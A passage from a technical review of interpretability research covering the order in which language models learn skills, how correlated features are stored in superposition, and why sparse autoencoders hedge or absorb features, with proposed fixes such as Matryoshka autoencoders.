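Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for similar dependencies in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. A simple task might be to turn "run" into "running" or to put a word in capitals, and a composite task might be to do both. They tested saved versions of each model from the first trillion tokens of training and recorded when its accuracy on each task first passed 80 percent.

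Different models learned the tasks in similar orders. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64, even though some models had very different training data. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then tasks that require knowledge, such as translation, and finally more complex tasks. The orders agreed much less when the researchers measured progress relative to each model's own best score.

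In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged at the same time as its parts or after them. In 19 it emerged before one part, and in 3 before both. These results fit a hierarchy of skills, but they are weak evidence that skills aren't learned independently. If a model has 85 percent accuracy on each of two operations and its errors are independent, it will get both right only 72 percent of the time. It will therefore pass the 80 percent threshold later on the composite, even if neither skill helped it learn the other. The parity experiments are more convincing because the researchers removed the simpler tasks and measured the effect.

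A second result is harder to explain if skills are learned separately. Emmy Liu and colleagues summarised each task by the activity it produced inside the model, then used tasks with similar activity to predict the learning curve of a composite task they had left out. The predictions explained between 68 and 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model. When they left out the other composite tasks too, the average error in predicted accuracy rose by 13.5 percentage points. Composite tasks therefore seem to share a requirement that their parts lack, perhaps a separately learned ability to chain operations.

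Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, offer a formula that allows for such dependencies. They replace the quantization model's learning time of 1/p with

T ∝ κ/p,

where p is the fraction of examples that need the skill and κ is its difficulty given what the network already knows. Learning one skill can therefore make another easier without changing how common it is. If κ is the same for all skills and never changes, the formula reduces to the original one.

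It also implies that the data can determine whether a hierarchy forms at all. Suppose a complex task is four times as hard to learn from scratch as a simpler one, but easy to learn by building on it. If the two are equally common, the network learns the simpler task first and can reuse it. But if the complex task is more than four times as common, the network learns it first, without building on the simpler one. Minniti and colleagues found this reversal in networks trained on logical tasks that build on parities. When the complex tasks were 1.1 times as common as the simpler ones, the networks learned the simpler ones first, but at a ratio of 5 they learned most of the complex ones first. Minniti and colleagues also analysed a small transformer that converts numerals into English words, and found that the components it learned later tended to be useful in fewer cases. They have not tested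 the theory on large language models.

### What the independent-skill model still explains

The quantization model needs only many abrupt improvements at different times to explain smooth loss curves, so this explanation does not require skills to be learned independently. In an experiment by Minniti and colleagues with 64 separate parity tasks, the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task. More common tasks also tended to be learned earlier, with a rank correlation of -0.80 between frequency and learning time. Frequency is therefore a useful guide to the order of learning when skills are equally difficult and do not build on one another.

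A hierarchy of skills can also produce a power-law loss curve, so such a curve is not evidence that skills are independent. Suppose each level of a hierarchy has three times as many skills as the level below, and each skill is 3^(α+1) times rarer. The k-th most common skill then has a frequency of roughly k^(-(α+1)), as the quantization model assumes. Minniti and colleagues built tasks with this kind of structure and trained networks of ten widths on them. The scaling exponents for parameters were within 6 percent of the prediction. The exponents for data were off by 10 to 27 percent and depended on which part of the curve they fitted.

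Counting skills has also led to a better scaling law for models that train repeatedly on limited data. In the original quantization model, parameters and data each set a separate limit on the number of skills a network can learn. The Chinchilla law also treats them separately, adding one term for model size to another for data, so it predicts that a shortage of data raises the loss by the same amount in small and large models. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the increase was greater for larger ones. Their alternative, SoftQ, also limits the number of skills, but the limit depends on model size and data together. It fitted the results better than either the Chinchilla law or the original quantization model, and predicted held-out results more accurately.

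## Do theories of independent features predict how networks store features?

Theories that assume features are independent predict fairly well how much the directions of stored features overlap on average. They are much worse at predicting which features overlap, and they can be wrong about whether an overlap is harmful. When two features often occur together in the data, a network can use one to help reconstruct the other, but these theories treat every overlap as noise.

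### Superposition with independent features

A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a layer represents more features than that, along directions that overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a small network that does this. Its input is a list of features. Each is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The network compresses the features into m numbers, h = Σ_j x_j w_j, where w_j is the direction for feature j. It then reads each feature back out along the same direction:

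x̂_i = ReLU(|w_i|² x_i + Σ_(j≠i) (w_i·w_j) x_j + b_i).

The first term is the signal from feature i. The sum is interference, the effect of the other active features, and b_i is a trainable constant. Training reduces the squared difference between x̂ and x.

Without the ReLU, superposition never lowers the loss. Elhage and colleagues adapted the equations of Saxe and colleagues for linear networks to show that every squared overlap between features adds to the loss, so the best linear network stores the m most important features and drops the others. With the ReLU, negative interference adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets an inactive feature's negative sum to zero.

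The simplest arrangement that exploits this is an opposite pair, in which two features share one dimension with weights 1 and -1. The readout is exact when only one of them is active. When both are, they partly cancel: the stronger feature reads out as the difference between the two, and the weaker one as zero. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, compare the cost of this error with the benefit of storing the second feature at all. If each feature is active with probability p, and both are active with probability p₁₂, then for values between 0 and 1 the two amounts are

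benefit = p/3 - p²/4  and  cost = p₁₂/3.

The independence assumption affects the calculation only by setting p₁₂ to p². For p = 0.05, the benefit is 0.0160 and the penalty is 0.0008, so the pair is clearly worthwhile.

Correlation changes which features a network should store as opposite pairs. Suppose A and A' are each active 5 percent of the time, and when one is active, the other is also active half the time. B and B' have the same relationship, and the two groups are independent. Two dimensions can hold all four features as two opposite pairs. Pairing A with A' and B with B' causes ten times as much error on average as pairing A with B and A' with B', so the better layout puts A at right angles to A'. Elhage and colleagues also found in trained networks that correlated features tended to be at right angles, while features that rarely occurred together tended to be opposite each other.

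When there are too many independent features to store them all in opposite pairs, they form regular shapes. With five features in two dimensions, each zero 80 percent of the time, the network stored four as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. When each was zero 90 percent of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon have a positive overlap of 0.31, so removing the interference between them requires a negative bias b_i. In other settings the features formed triangles and tetrahedrons.

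These shapes are regular because all pairs of features are interchangeable in the data. If all features are independent, equally common and equally important, only the angles between their directions matter, and the problem resembles spreading points that repel each other over a sphere. Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this structure seemed "too elegant to be true", and thought it might be partly specific to their model.

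In a large layer, random feature directions overlap almost as little as the best possible arrangement. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the squared overlaps between d directions of length 1 in m dimensions must add up to at least d(d - m)/m. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this means a typical overlap of at least 0.030, compared with 0.032 for random directions.

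### Clusters and circles

In language models, however, related features cluster together, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They cite studies including *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which examined Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They also cite work that found the months of the year arranged in order around a circle.

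If interference is only noise, both arrangements are wasteful. Neighbouring months on an evenly spaced circle have a normalised overlap of 0.87, far more than two random directions in a large layer would have. January and February also tend to occur in the same texts, so the result for correlated pairs suggests that their directions should be at right angles.

Prieto and colleagues explain this by showing that interference can carry useful information. The smallest example has two features that are always active together, each with value 1, and one dimension to store them in. If both features have weight 1/√2, the compressed value is 2/√2. Multiplying it by 1/√2 gives 1, the right answer for both features, and half of that value is interference from the other feature.

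| | Shared direction | Opposite pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1/√2 and 1/√2 | 1 and -1 |
| Readout when both features are active | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Readout when only the first is active | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 2 |

The opposite pair fails completely on the only input that occurs. If the features sometimes occur separately, the shared direction also makes errors, because it represents both features the same way. With these weights and no added constants, the shared direction has the lower squared error if both features are active in more than a fifth of the inputs that contain either. For independent features that are each active 5 percent of the time, that share is under 3 percent, so the opposite pair has a much lower error.

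The same mechanism works for larger groups. The best linear network projects the data onto its m principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. If the data vary only along those directions, the reconstruction is exact. After subtracting the averages, the interference on feature i is then

(1 - |w_i|²) x_i,

so it is proportional to the feature that it supposedly disturbs. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

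The projection, which uses correlations between features, also needs smaller weights. Storing d features separately, with a ReLU to filter out the interference, requires directions of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about d. The squared weights of a projection onto m dimensions add up to m, which is ten times smaller with 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions. Weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks the weights, therefore favours the projection.

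### A ring of twelve features

Prieto and colleagues tested when a network uses each mechanism by generating data with twelve features arranged in a ring, like the months. Nearby features were often active together. They trained networks with layers of different sizes, both with and without a ReLU.

With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as the linear network did. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs. With twelve, every feature was at right angles to the others, so the weights no longer showed the circle.

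An idealised circle of the twelve month features captures a seasonal pattern well but an individual month badly. The features sit 30 degrees apart in two dimensions, each with a squared length of 1/6, so the squared weights add up to 2 instead of 12. If the features' deviations from their averages follow a cosine around the circle, peaking in January and lowest in July, the readout reproduces all twelve deviations exactly, and five sixths of each comes from interference. But if only January deviates from its average, by 1, the readout is 0.17 for January and 0.14 for both December and February.

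Six dimensions are exactly enough for six pairs of opposite directions, which can represent the twelve months with one direction each. Pairing features from opposite sides of the ring causes little interference because they are rarely active together.

*Toy Models of Superposition* already included correlated features, but only in pairs. Prieto and colleagues note that projecting those data onto their principal components would make the two features in each pair indistinguishable. By contrast, twelve features whose correlations change gradually can share two dimensions and still each have a different direction.

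### Words in real text

Prieto and colleagues ran a more realistic test on Wikipedia text. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. This produced 1.6 million training samples, each a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that ignores word order (a "bag of words"). They trained the ReLU network from *Toy Models of Superposition* to compress and reconstruct these lists. Each word is one feature, so the true features are known, and their correlations come from real text.

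With 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back, as the argument about weight size predicts.

The features for the twelve months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. Prieto and colleagues also found a circle in the data, before any training, when they plotted the first two principal components of these features. A linear readout explained 98 percent of the months' variance, even though no two months were at right angles. As the layer grew, the months moved to right angles at smaller layer sizes than the Roman numerals, which are rarer.

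"Christmas" shows how the interference helps. When it was the only word in the input, its readout was about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81 percent of the test samples that contained "Christmas", the other words brought the readout closer to 1. "December", for example, raised it. A text that mentions every month does not produce a false "Christmas", because the months' contributions nearly cancel.

"Beatles" depended on its context even more. On its own, the word had a readout near zero, but in real samples the network explained over half of its variance. When words related to the band appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative constant suppress the false readout. The network therefore both uses correlations and filters interference for the same word, but as a result the readout is too weak when the word appears in an unusual context.

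Filtering remained important overall. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could explain at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear readout. The original account of superposition is therefore incomplete, but the ReLU still acts as a filter, as that account describes.

The clusters are also poor evidence that a network has stored the individual features well. Words formed meaningful clusters even when the network explained less than 30 percent of their variance. With 200 dimensions, the words for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology already had separate regions, although the network reconstructed many of these words only partially. A plot of the directions can show that the network groups "barometric" with other weather terms, but not whether it can distinguish "barometric" from those terms.

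Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters in a second collection of web text, where the days of the week formed a circle. Both patterns also appeared in a two-layer transformer trained to report which words had occurred so far. These tasks reward remembering which words are present, whereas a language model predicts the next word. The experiments therefore show that correlations are enough to produce the patterns, but not that they are the cause in large language models. There is still no complete theory of when a network will use correlations and when it will filter interference.

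### Correlations determine which features interfere

A theory of identical, independent features can predict that a network will arrange them in a pentagon, but not which features will be neighbors. Swapping any two features gives an equally good solution, so their order depends on the random starting weights.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, measured how much correlations reduce this freedom. Their networks had to compress an input into fewer dimensions than there were classes, then pick the class with the most evidence in the input. For each kind of data, they trained ten networks from different random starts and compared the angles between classes in all 45 pairs of networks, using a correlation that equals 1 when the pattern of angles is the same.

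| Input data | 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 90 classes in 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Correlated in pairs | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Correlated around a ring | 0.92 | 0.80 |

With correlations around a ring, networks trained from different starting weights arranged the classes in the same order. This helped adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a network misclassify it, transfer between networks. The attacks exploited interference, and an attack designed for one network succeeded on another 5 percent of the time with independent inputs, 33 percent with paired correlations and 98 percent with ring correlations. A theory of independent features would therefore suggest that attacks rarely transfer, although correlations in the data can make them transfer almost every time.

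In the paired data, the networks placed correlated classes at right angles, as in *Toy Models of Superposition*, instead of close together like "December" and "Christmas". The difference in task may explain this. When a network reconstructs a text, "December" is evidence for "Christmas". When it has to choose between two classes that are often active together, evidence for one that also counts toward the other makes the choice harder. If so, the layout can't be predicted from the correlations alone, because the same correlation can make an overlap useful for one task and harmful for another.

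Image classifiers also developed consistent layouts when Stevinson and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10 with only two dimensions before the output. The overlaps between the ten classes were almost identical across random starts, and similar classes, such as cats and dogs, were close together. When they instead started from a network pretrained on millions of other images, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, but the order of the classes became random. They suggest that the layout reflects which classes a network confuses, so it can change as the network improves even if the images stay the same.

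### Does the spectral theory need independence?

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, describe the layout of all the features at once instead of comparing them in pairs. They start from a measure that Elhage and colleagues introduced, the share of a dimension that feature i occupies:

D_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)².

A feature at right angles to all the others has D_i = 1, and each member of an opposite pair has D_i = 1/2. These shares add up to at most m. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if they add up to exactly m, the features divide into groups that occupy separate subspaces at right angles to one another. Within each group, the features' directions together cover every direction of their subspace equally. This explains the pairs, polygons and other shapes in the toy model.

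The proof uses only the weights, so it does not require the features to be independent. It does require the shares to add up to m, which Ivanov and colleagues verified only in toy models. They trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 features each, and the total was close to m throughout.

The condition can also hold for correlated features. In the two-feature example, each feature has D_i = 1/2, for a total of 1, whether the features share a direction or form an opposite pair. The twelve features on the idealised circle have D_i = 1/6 each, for a total of 2. The condition holds for any projection onto m principal components. It is not known whether it holds for networks that combine shared directions with filtering, as in the experiments on text.

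Because D_i contains only squared overlaps, it can be the same for helpful and harmful interference. The shared direction and the opposite pair have identical values, although the shared direction reconstructs two simultaneous features perfectly and the opposite pair erases them. The full table of overlaps shows the difference in sign, but telling which layout is better also requires knowing how often the features occur together.

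Ivanov and colleagues draw a related distinction between incidental and structural interference. Interference is incidental when features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", and structural when the shared space represents a real relationship, as with the days of the week. They argue that methods which break activations into separate directions, such as sparse autoencoders, discard the information in structural interference.

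### Scaling laws from random overlaps

Overlap between features may also explain why larger language models have lower loss. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a version of the toy model in which features occur independently but with different frequencies. When the network stored only the most common features, the loss came from the ones it left out, much as in the quantization model, and how it fell with size depended on the feature frequencies. When the network stored all the features in superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m for a wide range of frequencies.

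The error from interference is proportional to the squared overlap between feature directions. When there are many directions in m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the loss.

Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its weights in the output layer as its direction. The average squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/m. After they subtracted a constant for the part of the loss that does not depend on size, the remaining loss fell as m^(-0.91), close to the predicted m^(-1).

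Only the second step of the explanation depends on independence. The first uses a lower bound on overlaps that holds for any set of directions, so the measured overlaps do not show that the directions are random. For example, twelve vectors of equal length, evenly spaced around a circle, have an average squared overlap of about 0.45, the minimum for twelve directions in two dimensions. A language model could therefore match the 1/m prediction even if its features formed circles and clusters.

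The second step does rely on something like independence. Suppose 20 features are active in a layer with 1,000 dimensions, each with value 1 and an overlap of magnitude 0.032 with the same other feature. If the signs of the overlaps are unrelated, the total interference is typically about 0.14. If features that occur together all have overlaps of the same sign, the total is 0.63, and the squared interference is 20 times larger. Whether this adds to the loss depends on whether the other feature is present, which cannot be determined by adding up squared overlaps.

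Correlations could also change the exponent. If a network relied entirely on projection, its loss would be the variance outside the first m principal components. If the variance of the k-th component were proportional to k^(-1.5), for example, the loss would fall as m^(-0.5). An exponent near 1 in language models therefore gives some support to the idea that the remaining interference behaves like noise, but the support is limited because larger models in these families are also deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth should contribute to the loss, but they have no separate theory of how.

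*Emergent phases of superposition* extends this theory and depends more directly on independence. Guo and colleagues treat the interference on each feature as Gaussian noise, unrelated to that feature's own value. This is the opposite of constructive interference, which is proportional to the feature's value. They predict that a narrow layer leaves some features out, even if all are equally common, and that it stores them all once its width exceeds roughly

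E ln(n/E),

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. With 10,000 features and 50 active, this is about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. Networks trained on independent features agreed well with the theory.

The theory was less accurate when some features were more common than others, even though they were still independent. It predicted that unequal frequencies would barely affect the loss in wide layers, but the measured loss fell as the frequencies became more unequal. Common features took up a larger share of the dimensions, which reduced the interference on them. Guo and colleagues could explain the direction of this effect by letting the share vary, but their calculation is accurate only for small differences in frequency. They consider correlations only in a form that treats all features alike, so the theory cannot represent "December" as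 more strongly correlated with "Christmas" than with "summer".

Independence can reverse the apparent effect of weight decay. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, strong weight decay reduced superposition because the network dropped the less common features. In the text experiments, weight decay led the network to store correlated words along shared directions. The two results are compatible because independent features have no common structure to share, so a network with smaller weights stores fewer of them.

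The measurements differ as well. Liu and colleagues counted a feature as represented if its direction had a length of more than 1/2. Five features that always occur together with the same value can share one dimension with weights of 1/√5, or about 0.45. The network would reconstruct all five perfectly, but none of them would count as represented.

### Circles without correlated features

Some geometric structure does not come from correlations in the data. A network trained on modular addition arranges the numbers in circles even if every pair of numbers appears equally often. Prieto and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something, such as the word "December", is present. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as an angle or a coordinate. If a network stores the sine and cosine of an angle, plotting one against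 the other gives a circle, whether or not any features are in superposition.

They tested this with the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. A network learned to predict which of eight compass directions one city lay in from another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the network had no patterns of co-occurrence to learn from. It still learned a map. A linear readout fitted to the coordinates of some cities predicted the positions of the others, explaining 98 percent of the variation.

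The network also used the map to answer. Its accuracy fell only from 98 to 93 percent when Prieto and colleagues kept just the directions that encoded the coordinates, but fell to 22 percent when they removed just those directions. For modular addition, accuracy fell from 100 to 94 percent when they kept just the corresponding directions, and to 3 percent when they removed them.

A circle in a network's weights is therefore not enough to show that the training data contained correlated features. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together. This works well when there is only one possible explanation, as in their experiments. The months in a language model are harder to interpret, because neighbouring months occur together in text and the model may also need to calculate which month comes three months after November. Changing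 how often the months occur together while keeping the calculation the same would help separate the two causes, but a large language model would have to be retrained on altered text.

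## What do sparse autoencoders get wrong when features occur together?

When features occur together, a sparse autoencoder may merge them into one direction, or stop detecting a general feature whenever a more specific one is present. Both errors lower the training loss, so better optimisation does not remove them. A proof shows that training recovers all the features if they rarely occur together. The proof treats the autoencoder's neurons as independent, so it requires far more neurons than simulations need.

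### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to undo superposition, by finding the separate features behind a layer's activations. The autoencoder has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the layer it analyses. Its hidden neurons are known as latents, to distinguish them from the features they should detect. Given a list of activations x, latent i computes

z_i = ReLU(e_i·x + b_i),

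and the autoencoder's reconstruction of x is

x̂ = c + Σ_i z_i d_i.

The encoder direction e_i determines when the latent fires, and the decoder direction d_i is what it adds to the reconstruction. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, and c is a constant. Training minimises

|x - x̂|² + λ Σ_i z_i,

where the second term penalises activity, so that only a few latents fire on each input. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents.

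A sparse autoencoder should find the true features if they are sparse and nearly independent. When only a few features are active and their directions overlap little, any other combination of dictionary directions that gives the same x needs more latents. Independence makes each feature appear in many different combinations, so its direction is the only thing shared by all the inputs that contain it.

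Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They used four features at right angles, one present in 25 percent of inputs and each of the others in 5 percent. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all four perfectly.

### Too few latents

Dictionaries for language models probably have fewer latents than the model has features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) study the case where the features are also correlated. Their smallest example has one latent and two features, f₁ and f₂, which are at right angles and have length 1. Suppose f₁ is present in 25 percent of inputs, and f₂ in a fifth of those and no others.

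The best use of the latent might seem to be to represent f₁ and ignore f₂. To see why training does something else, suppose the latent uses the same direction to detect and to reconstruct, at an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂. The squared error is then

sin²θ when f₁ occurs alone, and 1 - sin 2θ when both features occur.

For a small angle, these are about θ² and 1 - 2θ. A slight tilt therefore costs almost nothing when f₁ is alone and saves much more when both are present, so some tilt always pays, however rare f₂ is. The average error is

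0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 - sin 2θ),

which is lowest when tan 2θ = 0.5, at an angle of 13 degrees. The error falls from 0.050 to 0.038, and the latent contains 0.24 units of f₂ for every unit of f₁. In the trained autoencoder, the ratio was about a quarter. If f₂ accompanied f₁ three quarters of the time, the best angle would be 40 degrees, almost halfway between the two features.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not remove the tilt, because f₂ never occurs alone, so the tilted latent fires no more often than an untilted one would. Chanin and colleagues call this tilt feature hedging.

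The features do not need to form a hierarchy. Suppose the latent has value 1 exactly when f₁ is present, and the constant c is free to adjust. The best decoder direction is then the average input with f₁ minus the average input without it, which is

f₁ + [P(f₂ given f₁) - P(f₂ without f₁)] f₂.

| How f₂ occurs | Chance with f₁ | Chance without f₁ | Predicted amount of f₂ | Amount in the trained latent |
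|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| Only with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Positive |
| More often with f₁ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive, unless the sparsity penalty is strong |
| Less often with f₁ | 0.1 | 0.2 | -0.1 | Negative |

With a second latent, the autoencoder recovered both features in the last two cases, so the failures there came from having too few latents. Negative correlations may be the more common problem in practice, since a text about one topic usually leaves out most others. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

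Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continuing to train it. If an old latent had included a component of a missing feature, it should lose that component once the feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with an autoencoder that trained on the same text without the new latents. They tested dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Hedging was much stronger with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it occurred in every dictionary they tested.

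One added latent responded to style sheets in web pages. Adding it most changed an old latent that detected "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets. The theory predicts this kind of relationship. The exact amounts of hedging are less certain. Chanin and colleagues corrected for noise by subtracting the movement along random directions, but ordinary training noise may be larger along the directions of new latents, which tend to lie where activations vary most.

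### Too few active latents

Allowing too few latents to fire at once has a similar effect, even when the dictionary is large enough. *Sparse but Wrong* tests this with 50 correlated features whose directions are at right angles to each other, with 11 active on average. An autoencoder with 50 latents recovered every feature when 11 latents could fire at once, but every latent mixed several features when the limit was five.

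The mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit. Researchers usually compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents, and the correct dictionary would have scored worse on that comparison. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when the limit is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

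Nobody knows how many features are truly active per token in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how much the decoder directions overlap, because mixing features makes the directions more alike. On Gemma-2-2b and a small Llama model, the overlap rose sharply below about 200 active latents per token. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best near 200. Many published autoencoders use fewer than 100. The overlap is more useful for ruling out values that are far too low than for finding the best one, since in one layer of Gemma it barely changed over a wide range.

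### When a specific feature implies a general one

A different problem, called feature absorption, appears when there are enough latents for every feature. In a second test with four features, *A is for Absorption* made one of the rarer features occur only when the common one did. The common feature's latent then stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent reconstructed both.

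For example, the general feature might be "starts with S" and the specific one the word "short". With one latent for each feature, both must fire on "short", for a total activity of 2. If the latent for "short" adds both directions by itself, the total is 1 and the reconstruction is just as good. In the experiment, the two features occurred together in 5 percent of inputs and the general one occurred alone in 20 percent, so absorption reduces the average activity from 0.30 to 0.25. If decoder directions must have length 1, the absorbing latent must fire more strongly, and the average is 0.27. Chanin and colleagues proved that every step towards absorption lowers the penalty without adding any error.

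If the specific feature sometimes occurs alone, absorption causes errors because that feature's latent wrongly adds the general feature's direction. When the specific feature was alone in 5 percent of its occurrences, absorption was only partial, and the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. If the two features were independent, the specific feature would occur without the general one three quarters of the time, and absorption would cause large errors.

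Chanin and colleagues found a real case in an autoencoder that Google DeepMind had released for Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but on "short" it did not fire, and a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent overlapped with the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as the first latent did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

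They tested hundreds of autoencoders for language models on this spelling task and found absorption in all of them. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly replaces it. Absorption matters most for anyone using a latent to detect something, such as deceptive behaviour. The latent can miss arbitrary cases even when the examples that activate it most strongly all look right.

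Absorption became more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, whereas hedging is worse in narrow ones. Changing the dictionary's width therefore reduces one error but worsens the other.

### A proof that treats neurons as independent

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved that a simplified autoencoder can recover every feature if each input is a sum of a few features with random directions and the features rarely occur together. Of the inputs that contain one feature, the fraction that also contain any particular other feature must be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. In simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as this fraction approached the limit of about 6 percent.

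Independent features easily satisfy this condition. If three of the 256 features are active at a time, any given feature is active about 1 percent of the time that another is. But "starts with S" is active 100 percent of the time that "short" is, so the theorem does not cover the hierarchies that cause absorption. With a million features, the limit would be 0.1 percent, which many pairs of related words would exceed.

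The proof also removes the interaction between neurons. In an autoencoder that uses the same direction w_m to detect and to reconstruct, the gradient for neuron m depends on x - f(x), the difference between the input and its current reconstruction. Chen and colleagues multiply the reconstruction by a scale a and let a shrink to zero. The gradient then depends only on x and the neuron's own weights, so each neuron learns independently of the others. This is the same simplification as dropping the interaction term from the mean-field equations.

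Without interaction, nothing steers a neuron towards a feature that the others have missed. The proof therefore needs enough random starting directions for every feature to have a neuron that is already well aligned with it. The required number is roughly

n (1/p)^(1/h²),

where p is the fraction of inputs on which a neuron fires and h is the strength of a feature in an input of length 1. When three equally strong features are active at a time, 1/h² is 3. With 384 features and p = 0.01, the formula gives 384 million neurons.

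Chen and colleagues let the neurons interact in their simulations and recovered all the features with at most three neurons per feature, or 1,152 neurons in this example. They explain that once one neuron has learned a feature, the reconstruction f(x) includes it and the remaining error x - f(x) no longer does. Other neurons then stop being drawn to that feature and can learn something else. Assuming that the neurons learn independently therefore makes learning look much harder than it is in this example.

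The comparison does not prove that interaction accounts for the whole gap. The theorem gives a sufficient number of neurons, which may be more than independent neurons need, and the simulations also adjusted each neuron's threshold during training. But even under the generous assumption that each of the 1,152 neurons independently learned one of the 384 features at random, about 19 features would have no neuron.

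The same subtraction makes absorption possible. Once the latent for "short" supplies the "starts with S" direction, the general "starts with S" latent has nothing left to reconstruct on that token. Interaction between latents therefore helps when features are nearly independent, but it can do harm when one feature implies another.

### Nested dictionaries and other repairs

The best-tested fix is the Matryoshka autoencoder (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*). Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors from several nested dictionaries, such as the first 128 latents and the first 512. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct every input by itself, so if a general latent in it fails to activate, later latents cannot make up for the error.

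On artificial data, this almost eliminated absorption. On Gemma-2-2B, absorption was much lower than in standard autoencoders with the same number of active latents, but reconstruction was slightly worse.

However, a Matryoshka autoencoder's inner dictionaries are small, so they hedge. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so *Feature Hedging* proposes balancing the two by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. With one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 made the two errors cancel almost exactly. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. On Gemma-2-2b, reducing the weight by a quarter at each step inwards beat both a standard autoencoder and a standard Matryoshka autoencoder on several measures, though one test of removing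 unwanted concepts favoured larger weights.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compares methods on synthetic data, where the true features are known. The data contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents and measured how well each latent detected its closest feature, using the F1 score, which is 1 when a detector makes no misses or false alarms. Matryoshka autoencoders did best, scoring about 0.88. Simple classifiers given the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect those features.

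Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but was poor at finding features. It chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. As the directions overlapped more, its reconstructions improved but its latents matched the true features less well, so subtraction during encoding is not enough to find the right dictionary. Stronger correlations between features similarly increased the variance that autoencoders explained but slightly lowered their F1 scores.

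Changing the sparsity rule has brought smaller gains. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, while BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch. The two performed almost equally well on the synthetic benchmark, but JumpReLU did better on Gemma-2-2b when many latents were active. Chen and colleagues adjust each latent's threshold until the latent fires at a chosen rate, which differs between groups of latents. This helped the autoencoder find rare features in their simulations, but the method does not address features that occur together.

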